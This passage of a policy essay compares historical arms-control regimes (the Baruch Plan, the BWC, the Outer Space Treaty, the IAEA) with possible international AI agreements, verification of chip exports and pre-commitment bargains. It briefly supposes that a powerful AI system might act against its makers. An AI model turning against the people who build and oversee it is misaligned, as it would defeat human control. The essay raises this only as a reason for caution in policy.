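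They caution that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Those who want to lead in AI first could also fairly reply that the American lead in 1946 was less useful than it looked, and that a bigger one might have made an offer harder to refuse. Even at the end of 1947, the United States had only 13 bombs and could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Europe. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot suggested that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviets accepted the Baruch Plan. Amodei's "stick" would presumably be gentler, but a rival would have to believe that the coalition might use it.

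American officials also misjudged how long their atomic lead would last. In September 1944, two senior science advisers warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Yet one later war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and America's to an automobile. A lead in AI may be just as hard to judge.

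### What held other agreements together

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five arrangements for technologies with both peaceful and military uses, and puts most weight on verification. The chemical weapons treaty lets one member demand an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed that convention and then ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 workers. Other governments learned about the programme only when a scientist defected in 1989.

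The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has lasted without inspectors, but governments had little to gain by breaking it. Cheating on an agreement about advanced AI could bring enormous gains, so the Biological Weapons Convention is the more worrying precedent.

Wasil and colleagues also found that lasting agreements gave capable states a reason to stay. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members with civilian nuclear power, and it reserves 13 of its board's 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, decide everything by consensus, and Russia has used this to block updates. An AI agency that gave every member a veto would probably face the same problem, and it would need to update its rules much more often.

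Enforcement was weak in nearly all five cases. Inspectors can report a violation to the Security Council, but a permanent member can then veto action against the violator, as Russia did to protect Syria over chemical weapons. An AI treaty would be harder to enforce, because the governments most likely to break it, the United States and China, both have vetoes.

### Three predictions

If the leading power writes the rules, AI rules will suit the United States while it stays ahead. They will be mostly voluntary and technical, and will spread with American exports. Events up to December 2026 largely fit this prediction. The United States could not stop the United Nations from creating its scientific panel, but no government has persuaded it to accept a binding limit on what it builds. On this view, the rules should start to change if China catches up.

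If mutual fear matters most, the two countries will agree on things that frighten both or that neither much wants to do, such as keeping humans in charge of military decisions and setting up the channel for reporting AI incidents. They will limit how capable their AI becomes only if both fear losing control of it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. This view fits the autumn of 2026 best, though the commitments required so little of either country that almost any theory could explain them.

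Nobody can yet test whether early law-making matters for AI. If it does, today's panels and draft principles will change little at first, but their wording will become useful when the leading powers suddenly want an agreement, as the wording of the 1963 Declaration did in 1966.

Future events could help distinguish the three. If the United States accepted a binding limit on something valuable while it was clearly ahead, that would be good evidence for Kennedy's claim. Signing the same limit just after China had caught up would suggest mutual fear.

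### The best objection to each strategy

A country that wins the race may not want limits. The United States had its best chance to restrict space weapons in the 1990s and did not try. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It is hard to see why a country that avoids limits to protect a narrow lead would accept them once that lead had widened.

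Supporters can reply that a powerful AI system might act against its makers, so even a selfish leader in AI would want to be careful. An American interceptor in orbit posed no such risk to the United States. They can add that democracies restrain their political leaders, as Congress did when it stopped Reagan's tests against satellites. This reply is good on accidents but weaker on power, because a leader in AI could make its systems safe for itself and still use them to dominate everyone else, and Congress restrained Reagan only while the Soviets were holding back too.

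Early rules may be empty or leave out what matters. The Outer Space Treaty left out conventional weapons, and the Shenzhen understanding has no published details. Harding (2020) argues in *Lessons from history* that the treaty's limited nature "was a feature and not a flaw". Diplomats did not wait until they could foresee everything, so a framework was in place before anyone landed on the Moon. She concedes that they did not provide for private companies, but this slightly overstates the gap, since Article VI makes governments responsible for what companies do in space.

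Her argument depends on governments adding to the framework later. The Antarctic countries did so when they agreed in 1991 to ban mining, but governments have never agreed on a general limit on conventional weapons in orbit. Part of the reason may be that the Antarctic countries had regular meetings and a right of inspection from the start, though they also had less to lose. An early AI agreement that included regular meetings and a right of inspection would have a better chance of growing into something useful than a statement of principles.

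### Promises made before anyone has won

As a middle course, governments could commit now to limits on whichever of them later gets far ahead. Each would give up part of an advantage that none of them has yet, whereas in the usual argument for lock-in, a leader gives up part of an advantage it already has. Such an agreement should be easier to sign, but the eventual winner would be more tempted to break it.

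Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner of the race could gain 10 by exploiting its lead and that the loser would then lose 20. If two countries are equally likely to win, each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. If both promise not to exploit a lead and keep the promise, each can expect 0, so both should sign. But once one country has won, it gains 10 by breaking the promise, so the promise will hold only if breaking it would also bring the winner a loss of more than 10.

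The record suggests that a signature alone is not enough to keep a country in an agreement. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, when Russia was too weak to make it stay. It left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran three years later, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Both withdrawals followed a change of president, so a rival would have to trust the next American government as well as the current one.

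Physical arrangements could give the winner more to lose by breaking its promise. Oppenheimer's group had this in mind when it proposed spreading atomic plants among countries. Harack and colleagues discuss a data center on neutral ground that both sides could verify. Advanced chips and the machines for making them also come from companies in several countries, so a winner that broke its promise might lose its supplies. That would work only if the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan were willing to defy a country that had just become far more powerful than they were.

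The country that expects to win also has the least reason to sign an agreement. With these numbers, a government refuses once it puts its chance of winning above two-thirds, and the White House talks as if its chance were higher. American officials also doubt that China would keep to an agreement. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* quotes Vice President JD Vance's answer to a question about pausing dangerous AI. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

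Better checks would answer Vance's doubt, though not the White House's confidence, and the United States has its own reasons to develop them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ways to confirm where exported chips are, who is using them and for what. Governments could have these checks in place within about a year. Avellar and Grunewald designed them to enforce American export controls, and so protect the American lead. They note that the same checks could later help monitor an international agreement, although China would have to accept them on chips it already owns, and the United States on its own chips.
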